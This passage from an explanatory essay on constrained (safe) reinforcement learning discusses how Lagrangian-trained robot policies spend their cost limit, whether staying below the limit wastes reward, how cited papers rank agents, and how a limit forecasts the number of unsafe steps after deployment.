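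Another test, which needs no new floor, is to put a robot running a frozen policy in the same position with the same sensor readings and vary only how many unsafe steps it has already taken. The Lagrangian penalty for the next unsafe step is $\lambda$ whether it is the first or the fortieth, so the best action is the same. A policy that rationed its unsafe steps would take more risks after 0 of them than after 40. The network used by Stooke and colleagues has a memory, so it could in principle keep count, but its training objective does not reward doing so.

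Policies that take the limit as an input will probably differ in how they respond to a new floor. CCPO's policy receives the limit but not the cost incurred so far, so on a more dangerous floor it has no input showing that its cost is too high. CDT and *CORMA* receive the remaining allowance, which would fall faster than usual. They could then act more cautiously, provided that their recordings include similar situations. This correction also needs a working cost signal after deployment, a requirement that the CDT researchers list as a limitation of their method.

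### Is unused limit wasted?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that stays well below its cost limit has performed badly. Fan and colleagues make the strongest case that it has. They argue that safe reinforcement learning methods should find the limit and improve reward while staying at it, although they acknowledge that staying below the limit doesn't always reduce reward.

The argument also depends on Ray and colleagues' claim that once an agent meets its cost limit, reducing its cost further makes it no safer. This is plausible for some limits. If a motor overheats only when its average torque exceeds a certain level, running it far below that level slows the robot down without protecting the motor any further. A limit may also already include a safety margin, as Stooke and colleagues mention, in which case a designer who wants the agent to stay further below it is adding a second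 margin for the same risk.

But the same paper by Ray and colleagues contains the best case for the opposite view. They measure safety during training by the cost rate, which counts all cost, not just cost above the limit, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They call this choice "potentially controversial". Their reasoning applies just as well to a trained robot. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, a collision within the limit is as bad as one beyond it.

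Reducing cost below the limit also counts in their rule for comparing agents. Among agents that meet the limit, one ranks above another if it has a lower cost rate and at least as much reward, or more reward and no higher a cost rate. For example, if one agent has a reward of 20 at a cost rate of 0.024 and another has 19.9 at 0.003, neither ranks above the other. The constrained problem does not include the cost rate.

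Later work has mostly kept the saturation argument and dropped the cost rate. *Constrained Decision Transformer* cites Ray and colleagues for its comparison rule, but ranks safe policies by reward alone. Yao and colleagues score only the excess above the limit. Stooke and colleagues did the same with the measure of total violation they used, although Achiam co-wrote both that paper and the Safety Gym paper. Cutting cost from 20 to 10 under a limit of 25 does not improve a method's score on any of these measures.

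Which view is right depends on how harmful each unit of cost is below the limit. Suppose the designer can express that harm in units of reward. A trip by the shortcut earns 4 more than the detour but includes 50 unsafe steps. If each unsafe step does harm worth 0.02, the total harm is 1, so using the allowance is worthwhile. If each does harm worth 0.10, the total is 5, and the robot would do better to take the detour every time, even though the limit permits the shortcut in half of its episodes.

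The two values balance at 0.08, which is the multiplier. A designer can therefore use a settled multiplier to see how much reward the last unit of cost adds. If a unit of cost does less harm than the multiplier, leaving some of the limit unused gives up more reward than the harm it avoids. If it does more, the extra reward isn't worth the harm, and the limit is too loose. With a true saturation point, cost below the limit does no harm, so the first case applies whenever the limit binds.

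Many designers introduce a limit because they can't put a number on the harm, but they can still judge the number that training produces. If the multiplier settles at 0.08, they can consider whether they would accept one more unsafe step for 0.08 of reward.

### Choosing a limit as a forecast

Where the constraint binds, the limit predicts the level of harm. A designer who sets the limit at 25 should expect about 25 unsafe steps per episode, even if they meant it as a worst case. For 100 robots that each run 50 episodes a day, that is 125,000 unsafe steps a day. Raising the limit to 35 would add another 50,000 a day, because training would use the extra allowance to increase reward.

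The forecast that cost will settle at the limit is rough, since fewer than half of the final costs from OmniSafe and Gronauer were within 20% of the limit. It is most useful when training has stabilised and the last units of cost add noticeable reward. A multiplier that stays clearly above zero late in training, while cost holds steady at the limit, suggests that the constraint binds. If the multiplier has stayed at zero for a long time, the task itself determines the cost. A designer can check by retraining with a slightly higher limit and seeing whether cost rises too.

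The forecast also applies only to the conditions in which the robot trained. If the floor, the hazards or the rewards for each route change after deployment, an ordinary frozen policy may have a very different cost. The designer then has to measure the cost again and resume training if it is too high.
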